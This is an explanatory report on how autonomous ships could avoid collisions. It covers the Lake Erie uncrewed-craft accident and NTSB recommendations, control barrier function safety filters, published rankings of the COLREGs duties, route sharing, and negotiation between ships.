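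The driver had six decades of boating experience and had taken safety courses several times. But only about a foot of the craft's hull showed above the water, and waves of about three feet would often have hidden it. At 20 knots the motorboat covered about 10 metres a second, so a driver who spotted the craft at 100 metres would have had about 10 seconds to recognise it and turn.

Electronics did not alert the motorboat's driver either. AIS would have revealed the craft's position, but the motorboat had no working AIS. *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026) adds that the motorboat's radar mast was folded down and its driver was not monitoring the radio. None of this broke the equipment rules for a boat of that size. Radar might not have detected the craft anyway, because fibreglass reflects radar weakly. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels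 After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the craft could not sound a warning.

Every coordination method discussed so far needs the other vessel's position and velocity. Without them, software cannot calculate a closest point of approach, assign a give-way role or choose a time to turn. A low fibreglass boat whose AIS fails could be almost undetectable to a large autonomous ship that relies on AIS and radar.

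### Monitoring from the shore

The craft was in "adapted hold" mode, in which it returned to preset waypoints whenever it drifted more than 150 feet (46 metres) away. A pilot was monitoring the craft from home, with its navigation cameras switched off. The NTSB judged this passive monitoring insufficient for an area that recreational boats often cross, and concluded that the craft had no proper lookout. Rule 5 of the COLREGs requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight, hearing and all other suitable means.

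In hold mode, the craft kept itself in place but, Schuler reports, could not assess nearby vessels and move out of their way. The pilot therefore had to do all the watching for traffic, even though the craft needed little help staying in place. This is why the NTSB wants monitoring to match a vessel's actual autonomy, as well as where and how it operates.

The Coast Guard took more care in its own trial on the Great Lakes. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026) describes six 33-foot Saildrone Voyagers that operated there between April and November 2026. Each carried radar, AIS and a camera, and remote pilots controlled them around the clock. That is expensive for a small research craft, but switching on existing cameras and having someone watch the feed would cost much less.

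Some people doubt that remote monitoring can ever satisfy the lookout rule. Swanson cites a Coast Guard officer's study which argued that uncrewed vessels do not comply with it. The NTSB's recommendations imply a less sweeping view, since they would let NOAA keep operating such vessels with better monitoring.

### Standards for being perceptible

The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked the Coast Guard to create a national framework of standards for perceptibility, collision avoidance and navigational safety, and to write those standards into regulations. It asked NOAA to make its craft perceptible, to test whether other boaters can detect them, and to match the level of monitoring to each craft's level of autonomy. It asked SeaTrac, which makes the SP-48, to make the boat easier to perceive.

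The test is the most useful of these for other makers, because it measures whether the vessels that use an area can detect the craft. Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026) notes that the recreational boats typical of this part of Lake Erie were unlikely to pick up the craft by radar or AIS. A transponder that works well among cargo ships may therefore do nothing for safety there. A good standard would specify the observer's equipment, speed and height above the water, the wave and light conditions, and the distance at which most observers must notice the craft. For autonomous ships, it should also test detection by other makers' sensors and software.

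Crewed boats have the same problem. In August 2022, a Coast Guard cutter with a crew of 21 collided with a 23-foot boat off Puerto Rico. NTSB's *Inadequate Lookout Leads to Collision Between Coast Guard Cutter and Small Boat* describes a subsequent safety alert that encouraged owners of small boats to fit radar reflectors and simplified AIS transponders. Both are cheap and make a boat visible to ships with the right equipment, but neither would have alerted the driver on Lake Erie.

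The United States has been slow to issue rules for autonomous vessels. According to the NTSB report, as Swanson quotes it, the Coast Guard drafted a circular on best practices for these vessels in September 2020 and had an internal instruction in draft from July 2021. The Coast Guard had published neither by October 2026. The international MASS Code does not cover a small research craft on a lake.

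In July 2026 the Coast Guard issued a notice about uncoordinated operations of unmanned craft. Maritime Professional's *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* reports that the Coast Guard strongly recommends that operators notify the Captain of the Port, the officer responsible for safety in the area, as early as practicable. They should also contact the nearest command centre and provide the information listed in existing Coast Guard guidance. Advance notice lets officials warn other traffic or object to a poor location. A warning would probably not have reached a driver who was not monitoring the radio, so advance notice cannot replace making the craft visible.

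## Two designs for behaviour that other ships can rely on

A vessel that others can detect may still do something they don't expect. Researchers have worked out two ways to let makers write their own software and still produce behaviour that other ships can rely on. One is a filter between a ship's planner and its engine and rudder, which blocks commands that would bring another ship too close. The other is a published ranking of the collision rules, from which every ship can work out which manoeuvres the others may legally choose.

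### A limit on how fast ships may close

The filter uses a control barrier function, a formula whose value is positive while a ship is safe and zero at the edge of danger. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets*, from January 2026, uses a simple one for each pair of vessels:

h = d² − D²,

where d is the distance between them and D is the minimum distance. The filter must keep the rate of change of h at or above −α × h, where α is a setting. With α at 0.01 per second, h can shrink by at most 1% of its current value each second. The permitted shrinkage therefore fades to nothing as the vessels approach the minimum distance, and h never becomes negative.

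Because h changes at a rate of −2d times the closing speed, the condition amounts to a speed limit:

closing speed ≤ α × (d² − D²) / (2d).

For ships 1,000 metres apart, with a minimum of 500 metres and α at 0.01 per second, the limit is 0.01 × 750,000 / 2,000, or 3.75 m/s (about 7.3 knots). It tightens as they approach:

| Distance apart | Permitted closing speed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 9.4 m/s (18.2 knots) |
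| 1,000 m | 3.75 m/s (7.3 knots) |
| 750 m | 2.1 m/s (4.0 knots) |
| 500 m | 0 |

A ship can stay within the limit by slowing down or by turning. If the planner's command already keeps the ship within the limit, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the permitted combination of thrust and rudder closest to that command.

With these settings the filter acts late. In the earlier crossing, ships A and B close at 8.7 m/s, so it would first act when they are 1.9 kilometres apart, 3.6 minutes before a collision. A's own software acts at 6 minutes and B's at 12. If their manoeuvres work, the filter does nothing, and the makers don't have to agree on timing. The filter is meant for cases like the one where both ships manoeuvred and ended up about 260 metres apart.

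### Sharing the avoiding

Each ship controls only its own part of the closing speed. The obvious arrangement gives each ship half the allowance. At 1,000 metres, A and B may then each approach at 1.875 m/s, so they stay within the limit without exchanging messages.

If B has no filter and heads straight for A at 4 m/s (about 8 knots) while A assumes that B is doing its half, A still approaches at 1.875 m/s and the ships close at 5.9 m/s. A would have to move away at 0.25 m/s to respect the limit. A's allowance shrinks to zero at 500 metres, and the formula makes A retreat only inside that distance, slowly at first. Although A obeys its own filter throughout, the gap keeps shrinking until it settles at about 140 metres, where A retreats as fast as B advances.

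Mismatched settings do less harm than a missing filter. If both ships take their half but use different values of α, they still stay 500 metres apart. If A's maker chose a minimum of 500 metres and B's chose 300, the two filters balance when the ships are about 410 metres apart.

These calculations assume that ships can change speed instantly. Real ships have to start slowing much earlier, so they must share the deceleration, and an equal split can require more than one of them can manage. Of the two ship models used by Lercher and colleagues, the shorter can slow by at most 0.24 m/s² and the longer by at most 0.0127 m/s². If they approach head-on at 5 m/s each from 2,000 metres, and must stop closing by the time they are 500 metres apart, they need a combined deceleration of 0.033 m/s². Half of that is 0.017 m/s², which is more than the longer ship can manage.

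Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, proposed dividing the work between robots in proportion to their acceleration limits. The longer ship would then contribute 5%, and the shorter one would do nearly all the avoiding, in practice by turning away. The shares must add up to 100%, so if each ship believes the other is nimbler and takes only 40%, a fifth of the necessary deceleration is missing. Their method lets robots estimate a neighbour's limits from its movements. That is harder at sea, where a ship may never have braked hard in view of another, so it would be safer for ships to publish their handling data.

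Dividing the work by ability helps, though it doesn't remove the problem. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of crowded teams of up to 30 robots of five types. The type most like a ship could only go forwards and steered like a car. In the largest teams, when the work was divided equally, 13.5% of the time these robots had no command that satisfied all their constraints. Dividing the work by ability reduced this to 6.6%.

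### Assuming the worst

In the January 2026 design, each vessel's filter assumes that every neighbour will do the most dangerous thing its engine and rudder allow, so vessels don't have to share their plans. Each vessel must still know its neighbours' positions and headings, and an upper bound on their top speed and rate of turn. It must also be able to move at least as fast as they can.

The speed condition is a serious restriction for ships, because in a pair with unequal top speeds, only the faster ship can guarantee the minimum distance by itself. A tanker with a top speed of 15 knots cannot guarantee that it will stay clear of a ferry steering towards it at 25 knots. *Least Restrictive Halfplane Control Barrier Functions for an Autonomous Hydrofoil Boat* (Trende and Ögren, 2026) uses a different barrier, designed for a boat with a limited turning circle, but its guarantee also fails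 if the obstacle approaches faster than the boat can travel.

Assuming the worst also forces ships to keep far apart. If B's top speed is 10 m/s, A's filter has to allow for B coming straight at it at that speed. With the settings above, A would have to start moving away at about 2.1 kilometres, even if B was drifting with its engine stopped. Ships using this filter would force each other off course when passing at 1 nautical mile (1.85 kilometres), the distance the Nautical Institute advises for restricted waters. In the simulations by Kim and colleagues, fewer than 5% of robots with a worst-case filter reached their goals in teams of 20 or 30, and many froze.

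### Trials with small boats

This caution requires much less extra distance between small, nimble boats. In *Distributed Control Barrier Functions*, the boats moved at 1 to 2 m/s, the minimum distance was 15 metres and α was 1 per second. By the same formula, a boat has to start retreating from a neighbour capable of 2 m/s at about 17 metres, 2 metres outside the minimum.

The researchers simulated boats that all set off across a 64-metre circle at once. They compared ordinary rule-following software, the filter and a combination of the two, over 100,000 encounters each. They counted a pass within 10 metres as a near miss and one within 3 metres as a collision.

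| | Near misses | Collisions | Extra time | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic rules only | 929 | 34 | 22% | 3.6% |
| Filter only | 174 | 0 | 24% | 25% |
| Both | 13 | 0 | 21% | 5.4% |

The combination did best overall. The rule-following software often slowed a boat until the encounter resolved itself, and the filter handled the rest. On its own, the filter has no preferred side and no roles, which probably explains the long detours.

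The near misses also show that the guarantee has exceptions. The filter measures between points 2 metres ahead of each boat's pivot, so boats that kept to the 15-metre minimum should have stayed at least 11 metres apart. A breach can occur when boats start too close together, when wind or current moves them, or when the constraints from several neighbours rule out every command. The filter then relaxes the conflicting constraints as little as it can and manoeuvres hard to restore the distance. This fallback is sensible, but it makes the guarantee weakest in crowded water.

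In each simulated run, all the boats used the same method, so the table is weak evidence of how well the method works near boats without a filter. A trial on the water gives better evidence. Three different uncrewed boats, the largest 16 feet (4.9 metres) long, crossed the circle repeatedly for about an hour alongside a small boat whose driver often ignored the rules and drove as straight as possible. The uncrewed boats avoided it and each other, but all three ran the same software, and the published results show tracks without passing distances. The rescue boats described earlier, which also had a safety filter, often came closer together than intended.

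### Ranking the rules in public

A filter doesn't determine which duty a ship should drop when it can't meet them all. Lercher and colleagues address this by giving each duty a score, which is zero if the ship meets the duty and more negative the worse the breach. For a collision, the score depends on the vessels' relative speed at impact.

Each ship has separate scores for collision, giving way and standing on with respect to every other ship, so in a four-ship encounter each ship has nine scores. This extends the COLREGs' pairwise rules to any number of ships without a separate rule for four-ship encounters. A regulator only has to specify which kinds of score outrank others.

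Lercher and colleagues follow the COLREGs in ranking collision avoidance first and not ranking giving way and standing on against each other. Mathematicians call a set with this kind of incomplete ranking a partially ordered set, or poset, and they call a game between players with such preferences a posetal game.

With an incomplete ranking, one outcome beats another if it differs in at least one score, and every score on which it does worse is outranked by one on which it does better. Take the earlier ship that had one vessel overtaking it and another crossing from starboard. Suppose it has four possible tracks, with these made-up scores:

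| Track | Collision | Giving way | Standing on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | −5 | −4 | 0 |
| Turn to starboard early | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Slow down a little | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Turn to starboard late | 0 | −2 | −3 |

Holding course ranks below every other option, because a perfect score for standing on can't make up for a collision. The late turn ranks below the early one, which is better at giving way and no worse at anything else. Neither the early turn nor slowing down ranks above the other, so the ship may legally do either. A program that simply added up the scores would give both a total of −3, so a small change in one weight would decide between them, and other makers would have no way of knowing which one the program would choose.

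The other ships have tables like this too, and each ship's table depends on what the others do. A set of tracks, one for each ship, is an equilibrium if no ship could get an outcome it ranks higher by changing only its own track. When all the ships use the public ranking, each ship in an equilibrium breaks the rules as little as it can, given what the others do. Lercher and colleagues call such a set of tracks legal.

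Makers can add private goals, such as a short voyage, below the legal duties, and can rank duties that the law leaves unranked, but they may not reverse a published priority. Lercher and colleagues prove that such additions can remove equilibria but cannot create any, so a maker's private goals can't make an illegal set of tracks acceptable.

In one test, each of three ships had to give way to one of the others and stand on for the other. The public ranking left 102 equilibria. Adding the goal of reaching the destination quickly reduced them to 17. When one ship then ranked giving way above standing on, 11 remained, and when another ranked them the other way round, 6 remained.

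### Choosing the same plan

Publishing a ranking is not enough to coordinate ships when many plans are acceptable. If each ship picks a different plan and sails its own part of it, the combination may be unacceptable, as with the two people in the corridor.

Lercher and colleagues propose a procedure called belief play. Each ship calculates the equilibria from its own full ranking and the public ranking for every other ship, then broadcasts the list. The plans that appear on every ship's list are exactly the equilibria of the real encounter, although no ship has revealed its private goals. The ships then use a public formula to choose the plan with the fewest and mildest breaches, and a fixed rule to break ties.

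Another procedure passes a single plan from ship to ship. Each ship replaces its own track with the best reply to the others' tracks, until no ship makes a change. In the tests this took 11 to 18 messages on average, compared with 22 to 271 for belief play. However, it could settle on a worse plan, and it is not guaranteed to settle at all.

Belief play requires a lot of common knowledge. The ships must share the ranking, the formula for choosing a plan, the tie-break and the exact definitions behind the scores. Those definitions still vary. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) counts a meeting as head-on within 5 degrees of the bow, half the angle in *Staying on Spec*. The ships must also agree on which ships are in the encounter and where each one is, and know which tracks each of the others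 could sail.

In the case study of seven encounters between two to four ships, the chosen plans contained no collisions but 13 breaches of lesser duties. For each breach, the researchers could show that the ship could not have done better on that duty without doing worse on another of higher or unranked priority. In the encounter that combines overtaking and crossing, every ship gave way as required, but two failed to stand on. The hardest case, with four ships, had five breaches, including a failure to give way to a fishing vessel.

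The researchers also tested ships that ignored the rules and sailed straight for their destination at full speed. Comparing the tracks with the public ranking identified the offender in three of four tests. In the fourth, sailing straight ahead happened to be legal because that ship was the stand-on vessel for both others. An accident investigator could use the same check without access to a maker's private goals.

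So far this works only if each ship commits to a complete track from a fixed list before the encounter starts. The largest case had 164,934 combinations of tracks, and that number grows exponentially with the number of ships. A breach that looks unavoidable might also have been avoidable on a track that wasn't on the list.

### Ships that turn slowly

Distance alone is a poor measure of danger for a large ship. In *Multimodal Trajectory Planning for Surface Vehicles using Turning Circle-based Control Barrier Functions*, Lee (2026) simulated a 320-metre tanker travelling at 15.5 knots, with a minimum turning radius of 640 metres. It followed a 34-kilometre route among ships that never reacted to it. Each of these ships had a safety zone around it, typically about a kilometre in radius, and a run counted as a success if the tanker finished in time without entering any of the zones.

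With a barrier based on distance, the tanker succeeded in 40% of runs in the lightest traffic and 20% in the heaviest. Lee then measured from the centre of the tanker's tightest turning circle, which ensures that a hard turn to one side remains possible. This raised success to between 65% and 77%. When the planner also compared all 16 ways of passing the four nearest ships on one side or the other, success rose to between 86% and 99%.

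A standard should therefore not impose the simple distance formula on every ship. It could instead require that an escape turn always remains available, and let each maker prove this for its own ship. In one busy run, Lee's best planner changed its choice of sides 26 times, which may be a drawback. The other ships held their courses, so the simulation can't show how they would have coped with these changes.

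The ranking deals with slow ships differently, by listing only tracks that each ship can sail. But the ships in the case study were unrealistically agile. At the usual starting speed of 5 m/s, their maximum turn rates give a turning radius of at most 167 metres, which is less than the length of either hull. With realistic turning circles, fewer tracks would be available, and more encounters might have no good plan.

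### Errors in position and speed

As the possible sensor error grows, the filter gradually lowers the permitted closing speed. If A measures B at 1,000 metres but could be wrong by 50, it has to calculate with 950, and the permitted closing speed falls from 3.75 to 3.4 m/s. A possible error of 0.5 m/s in B's speed lowers it further, to 2.9 m/s. Patil and colleagues use a planner that rules out unsafe velocities, and they similarly enlarge the area around the other ship by the largest expected position error and the set of forbidden velocities by the largest expected speed error. This approach works only while errors stay within the assumed bounds, so a false AIS position could defeat it.

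Errors in a ship's model of itself matter too. At sea, the hydrofoil boat kept further from obstacles than in simulation, which Trende and Ögren attribute to steering that did not respond quite as modelled. The error added clearance in this case, but a similar error on another ship might reduce it.

With a ranking, a small error can have a sudden effect. If A classifies an encounter as a crossing and B classifies it as overtaking, they calculate equilibria for two different games. Their lists might then have no plan in common, which would at least serve as a warning, but the lists might also overlap by chance.

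*Staying on Spec* offers a partial remedy. Its method calculates the positions and headings that the other vessel could have in the next few seconds, and uses them to calculate a lower and an upper score for whether a head-on or crossing duty applies. If one score is positive and the other negative, it is unclear whether the duty applies. Software could then follow Rule 14 and assume a head-on meeting. The paper reports tests with vessels up to 2.6 metres long, so the method's value for ships that must decide many minutes ahead is unproven.

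### Shallow water

A filter can treat land and shoals as extra obstacles, but each one leaves fewer permitted commands. Trende and Ögren's method represents a harbour as several straight boundaries and keeps the vessel out of any passage too narrow for a complete U-turn. Trende and Ögren consider this reasonable for a vessel that has no brakes and knows only its immediate surroundings. Lee's tanker would need about 1.3 kilometres of clear water for the turn, so the rule would keep it out of many port approaches. Lee's simulations leave out shallow water.

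Patil and colleagues cover each shoal with circles, which their planner can process quickly. In their examples, the circles covered 23 to 33% more area than the shoals. The extra area is harmless in open water but could block a narrow channel. In two simulated encounters near shoals, the ship stayed at least 550 metres from other vessels. If no safe velocity exists, the planner brings the ship to a stop. But a large ship takes a long time to stop, and if it is the stand-on vessel, slowing down also disrupts the other ship's plan.

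The regulator would have to decide where running aground belongs in a ranking. If it ranked level with collision, a ship could choose either, and if it ranked below collision, a ship would have to ground itself to avoid even a light contact. Other ships would also need to know that ship's draught and have a matching chart to work out which tracks it can sail. Lercher and colleagues' encounters don't include depth, so they don't show how well this would work.

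### Vessels that take no part

Among crewed ships that have no such software, the worst-case filter works best, as long as the ship using it has enough speed and room. A filter that relies on each ship doing half the avoiding is unsafe among them unless it can identify which neighbours are doing their half. If vessels with a certified filter announced it through a marker in their AIS signal, a ship could share the avoiding with them and assume the worst only of the others. The worst-case assumption would then become less restrictive as more ships joined.

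Belief play has no such fallback, because a crewed ship won't broadcast a list of equilibria. The autonomous ships could treat the crewed ship's track as fixed and work out their best replies, as they did with the rule-breakers in the case study. But they would have to predict that track at sea, whereas they already knew the rule-breaker's track in the tests.

### How much to standardise

A minimum guarantee requires the least from makers. A standard would have to specify the minimum distance for each class of ship, how ships share responsibility for avoiding each other, what handling data they publish, and what a filter does when no command satisfies it. Makers could use any planner with the filter, including a trained one that changes with updates. The guarantee would not make ships predictable at longer range, where most manoeuvres take place, and the small-boat simulations suggest that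 traffic with only a filter is safe but disorderly.

A shared ranking would settle more, but a full one would be close to a common algorithm, because every ship would need the same definitions, tie-breaks and messages. Regulators might get much of the benefit by declaring only that giving way outranks standing on when a ship can't do both. Many programs already work this way, the change would require no messages, and by Lercher and colleagues' proof it could not make any currently illegal plan legal. Ships would have fewer plans to choose from, though they could still choose different ones.

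A complete shared algorithm could also settle timing, which neither of the others does. It would have to be designed for joint use, because the Swedish and Genoa simulations showed that two copies of the same program can still interfere with each other.

The main objection to a common algorithm is that every ship would share its flaws. Suppose ten makers have equal shares of the traffic, and one maker's software has a flaw that causes a collision only when both ships have it, because a ship without the flaw would get out of the way. Both ships would have the flaw in one encounter in 100, but in every encounter if all ships ran that software.

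Defenders of a common algorithm can reply that variety produces its own flaws when different programs interact. Ten makers' programs form 45 mixed pairs, and each update by one maker means testing nine of them again. A common algorithm leaves only one pairing to test, and a correction can reach the whole fleet.

This reply works only if someone finds the flaw before it does much harm. That is hard with a complete planner, whose behaviour varies across thousands of possible situations. It is more realistic with a minimum guarantee, which is a short inequality that mathematicians can check. Each maker could also write its own code from the shared specification, so that a programming error would affect only that maker's ships. A mistake in the specification, such as a minimum distance too small for heavy seas, would still affect every ship. But the planners above the filter would differ, and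 most encounters should be over before the filter has to act.

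## Ships that tell each other their planned routes

Belief play, in which ships broadcast lists of acceptable plans, requires a great deal of shared software. A simpler step would be for each ship to broadcast its planned route, which AIS does not do. Suppose a ship is sailing at 12 knots and will reach a planned 30-degree turn in 5 minutes. Its AIS signal is no different from that of a ship that will carry straight on. Software that assumes the ship will hold its present course will be wrong by about half a mile when it predicts the ship's position 10 minutes from now. One of the three-ship encounters in the Swedish simulations became dangerous for this reason.

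### From one ship's chart to another's

An officer plans a voyage on an electronic chart as a series of waypoints, where the ship changes course, and usually adds a schedule. Another maker's equipment can read the plan only if it uses the same file format. The current format is S-421, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body. IEC (2021) specifies only the data format, meaning the content and structure of a route plan. According to iTeh Standards' *EN IEC 63173-1:2021* (2021), the standard covers digital signatures, which let the receiver check who sent a file and whether anyone has altered it.

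A ship can send its route file over the internet, and the IEC adopted a separate standard, SECOM, for this. Ships near each other can use AIS radio instead, but it carries little data, so ships in trials have broadcast only their next seven waypoints.

The VHF data exchange system (VDES) uses wider bandwidths than AIS to reach higher data rates, according to IMO's *Sub-Committee on Navigation, Communications and Search and Rescue (NCSR), 12th session* (2025). DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) lists the system's four components: AIS itself, a channel for short application-specific messages, and two channels for general data, one directly over VHF radio and one by satellite.

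Unless enough governments object before July 2027, IMO's *Resolution MSC.583(111)* (2026) will amend SOLAS to let ships that must carry AIS carry VDES instead from 1 January 2028. The requirement to carry one or the other covers passenger ships of any size, cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, and all ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages. The list of what either system must send ends with "other safety-related information" but does not mention planned routes or intended manoeuvres, so a ship could comply in 2028 without revealing more about its plans than it does today.

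### Sharing, announcing and negotiating

A shared route describes where a ship will go if nothing gets in its way, which is useful an hour ahead. But in an encounter, at least one ship usually has to leave its route, so the shared plan goes out of date when other ships need it most.

An announcement covers the next few minutes. For example, a ship might announce that it will turn 15 degrees to port in 5 minutes. In the earlier crossing, ship B's route would have shown A only a straight line. If B had announced that it was slowing to 6 knots and would stay at that speed, A would have had the information it needed to plan its turn.

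In a negotiation, ships propose manoeuvres to each other and accept or reject them. This requires both ships to use the same protocol and have enough time for several messages, whereas a ship can use another ship's shared route or announcement without replying.

### What navigators did with shared routes

The main trials of route exchange involved human crews. Europe's Sea Traffic Management project ran from 2015 to 2019 and equipped 311 ships, according to the *Sea Traffic Management Validation Project Final Report*. When two of these ships came within AIS range, each could display the other's next seven waypoints. On average, 75% of the officers who gave feedback felt that the project's services made operations safer. That average also covers services such as navigational warnings, so it is weak evidence about route exchange between ships.

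The project also linked 30 crewed bridge simulators. The services appeared valuable where ships had room to plan ahead, but the project could not directly show that they improved safety in dense, regulated traffic.

A smaller experiment, reported in *Are You Planning to Follow Your Route?* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2020), gives one reason for caution. It put 24 experienced navigators on simulated bridges in Sweden and Britain. Each of the six scenarios had three ships, and some navigators sailed it with shared routes and others without. The display could also predict where two ships would meet if both kept to their routes and current speeds.

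| | Without shared routes | With shared routes |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance when a ship acted (nautical miles) | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Average passing distance that resulted (nautical miles) | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Breaches of the COLREGs | 2 | 11 |

When ships shared their routes, the navigators acted earlier and the ships passed slightly further apart, but the navigators broke the rules more often. No ships collided. There were only 24 runs of each kind, too few for a statistical test, and an action counted as a breach even if the crews had agreed on it by radio.

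Eight of the eleven breaches came in scenarios that mainly involved crossings. In one, set in the Dover Strait, the shared routes suggested that no ships would come close if they all kept to their plans. An officer who relied on that might skip a manoeuvre that the COLREGs require. Shared routes helped in another scenario, south of the Isle of Wight, where radar showed no close encounter developing but the routes showed that all three ships would reach the same point at the same time, a danger that would otherwise have appeared late.

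Autonomous ships could face a worse version of the Dover problem. The COLREGs assign roles only when there is a risk of collision. Suppose ship A reads B's route, calculates that B will soon turn away, and therefore detects no risk. B cannot read A's route, so it projects both ships' present courses and calculates that A should give way. Each result is reasonable given the ship's data, but only B detects a risk of collision. Software should therefore assign roles from observed movement, and use routes only to choose among the manoeuvres that those roles allow.

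Predicted meeting points are also sensitive to speed. If a ship 12 miles from a meeting point slows from 15 knots to 14, it will be 0.8 miles short of that point at the predicted time. That is nearly the average passing distance in the experiment.

### Bargaining over a turn

Researchers have proposed negotiation protocols for ships since at least 2006. In the 2025 method of Wang and colleagues, the autonomous ship does nearly all the calculation, and the officer on the conventional ship only has to answer short messages.

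In the most detailed example, the conventional ship must give way in a crossing but does nothing. The ships are 3.14 miles apart. The autonomous ship opens the exchange and checks that both agree on the situation and their roles. It then suggests that the other ship turn 40.6 degrees to starboard. The conventional ship's captain offers 30. The autonomous ship comes down to 37, the captain goes up to 33, and they settle on 35. The exchange takes twelve messages, including acknowledgements.

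A bargaining rule called the Zeuthen strategy decides who should concede. Each ship has a satisfaction score, from 0 to 1, for every possible turn. If a ship gives its own proposal a score of U₁ and the other ship's proposal U₂, its tolerance for risking a breakdown is

(U₁ − U₂) / U₁.

The ship with the lower value has less to lose by accepting, so it makes the next concession. The autonomous ship doesn't know the captain's scores, so it estimates them with Bayesian learning. It starts with a probability for each turn that the captain might just be willing to accept, based on AIS records and the opinions of experienced captains. For each possibility, it also has an assumed chance that such a captain would offer 30 degrees. Multiplying the two and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives the new probabilities:

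| Turn the captain would just accept | Probability before the offer | Assumed chance of offering 30° | Probability after the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 20° | 10% | 5% | 2.6% |
| 30° | 35% | 5% | 9.0% |
| 40° | 30% | 45% | 69.8% |
| 50° | 10% | 30% | 15.5% |
| 60° | 5% | 10% | 2.6% |
| 70° | 2% | 5% | 0.5% |

The offer of 30 raises the average estimate from 35.1 to 40.8 degrees because the method assumes that captains open with less than they would accept. In this model, there is only a 5% chance that a captain who says 30 means it, so the software would probably misjudge captains who open with their real limit and press them for more.

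The bargaining added little in this encounter. Every turn either side proposed, from 30 degrees upwards, would have kept the ships farther apart than the safety distance, so the autonomous ship could have accepted the first offer. The most valuable message was probably the one that prompted the captain to give way at all.

The published first-round calculation also seems to swap the two ships' values. The method's formula gives 0.61 as the captain's score for a 40.6-degree turn, but Wang and colleagues enter it as the autonomous ship's score for the captain's offer. With the values corrected, the captain should have made the next concession. The error did no harm here, but if one maker copied it and another corrected it, their ships could each wait for the other to concede.

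The method also covers two other encounters. In one, the conventional ship should hold its course but turns to port for no known reason. After an exchange clarifies what the conventional ship is doing, the autonomous ship increases its own starboard turn from 23.5 to 53.5 degrees, because the smaller turn would have left very little room. In the other, the ships meet head-on. The autonomous ship plans to turn 26 degrees and asks the other ship to turn to starboard too. The other ship's captain refuses, proposes to hold course, and advises the autonomous ship to turn 40 degrees. The autonomous ship chooses 31 degrees and is the only one to change course.

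That last agreement is safer than the original plan, but Rule 14 requires both ships to turn. A captain who learned that autonomous ships give in would have a reason to refuse again, much as ships in the waiting game learn to let others turn first. A protocol should therefore let ships choose only between manoeuvres that the COLREGs permit, and treat a refusal as a warning that the other ship may not do its part.

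The evidence is limited in other ways. A licensed captain on the research team played the role of the conventional ship, and all three encounters involved only two ships. The simulations also left out the time it takes to exchange messages. The autonomous ship finishes its calculations in less than a second, but a person takes longer to reply. In the first encounter, the ships start about 9 minutes before their closest approach. If the captain takes 30 seconds over each of six replies, 3 minutes pass and the distance between them falls from 3.1 miles to 2.2. Aircraft avoid this delay by coordinating automatically, without negotiation between pilots.

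### One planner for a harbour

In a port, ships can send their routes to a central planner instead of bargaining with each other. *Automated Maneuvering of Networked Vessels in Confined Waters* (Eisenblätter, 2025) describes a trial in the port of Rostock in May 2025. Each vessel sent its planned track over the mobile phone network to a central computer, which looked for conflicts and sent back corrected tracks. The vessels were the 52-metre research ship Deneb, a 3.4-metre uncrewed boat, and a simulated catamaran that stood in for one under repair.

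For the three-vessel encounter, the planner first chose tracks jointly for the two vessels meeting head-on, with each passing to starboard. It then treated those two vessels as moving obstacles and planned a track for the crossing vessel, which slowed down. Under the port's rules, vessels in the main channel had priority over one joining it, even where the ordinary crossing rule would have given priority to the joining vessel.

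The closest pass, between the uncrewed boat and the simulated catamaran, was about 55 metres, against a required minimum of 50. The two real vessels stayed at least 168 metres apart. The trial therefore shows that real vessels can follow centrally planned tracks, but it didn't test them close to each other.

Central planning decides which vessel should move, and it can handle more than two vessels. But it needs an authority that every vessel obeys, which may exist in a port but not on the open sea. It can also be slow. Complex cases took up to about 90 seconds to calculate. At the port's speed limit of 6.5 knots, a ship covers 300 metres in that time, the full width of the critical area in the trial. The planner could take only limited account of unknown moving vessels, so a yacht without a data link would be a problem.

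### Missing equipment and lost messages

Many vessels will not take part in any of these schemes. VDES is voluntary, and small boats, like the motorboat on Lake Erie, may not even have AIS. If 30% of ships could negotiate and all ships met at random, both ships would have the equipment in only 9% of encounters. A single equipped ship still helps every ship that can read its broadcasts, which is a good reason to start with routes and announcements. But other ships must not treat silence as a promise, because a ship that has not announced a turn may still turn.

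Messages also get lost. If each of the twelve messages in the crossing negotiation had a 5% chance of disappearing, 46% of such exchanges would lose at least one. Resending each lost message once would cut this to about 3%, if the losses were independent, but would add further delay. Resending can't eliminate the problem, because the ship that sends the last message has no way to confirm that it arrived.

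Ships can avoid this problem by making only agreements that remain safe when one ship misses the final message. Suppose two ships meeting head-on negotiate to pass starboard to starboard instead of the usual port to port. If the final acceptance is lost, one ship may turn to port as agreed while the other turns to starboard under Rule 14, so both move to the same side. An agreement about how far each will turn to starboard is much less risky, since both ships still turn the right way if the exchange fails.

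### Protocols that do not match

Before the IEC published S-421, a shared format for route plans, IHO's *Information about S 421 Route Plan Exchange* warned that a format alone doesn't guarantee that systems work together, because each developer interprets it in its own way. Versions will also differ, since a second edition was in draft by February 2025, according to BSI's *Draft BS EN 63173-1 ed. 2.0* (2025).

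A protocol can leave out important maneuvers, as the vocabulary of Wang and colleagues does. Its messages allow a turn of at most 45 degrees, so a ship couldn't announce the 53.5-degree turn in the paper's own second encounter. The vocabulary also has no term for slowing down, which ship B needed to announce in the earlier crossing.

Makers can fix these problems through joint testing. In the Sea Traffic Management project, competing makers solved technical problems together, and their equipment exchanged routes successfully. A common vocabulary makes a ship's intentions readable but, like a message standard inside one vessel, leaves each maker free to decide when the ship gives way.

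### False messages and broken plans

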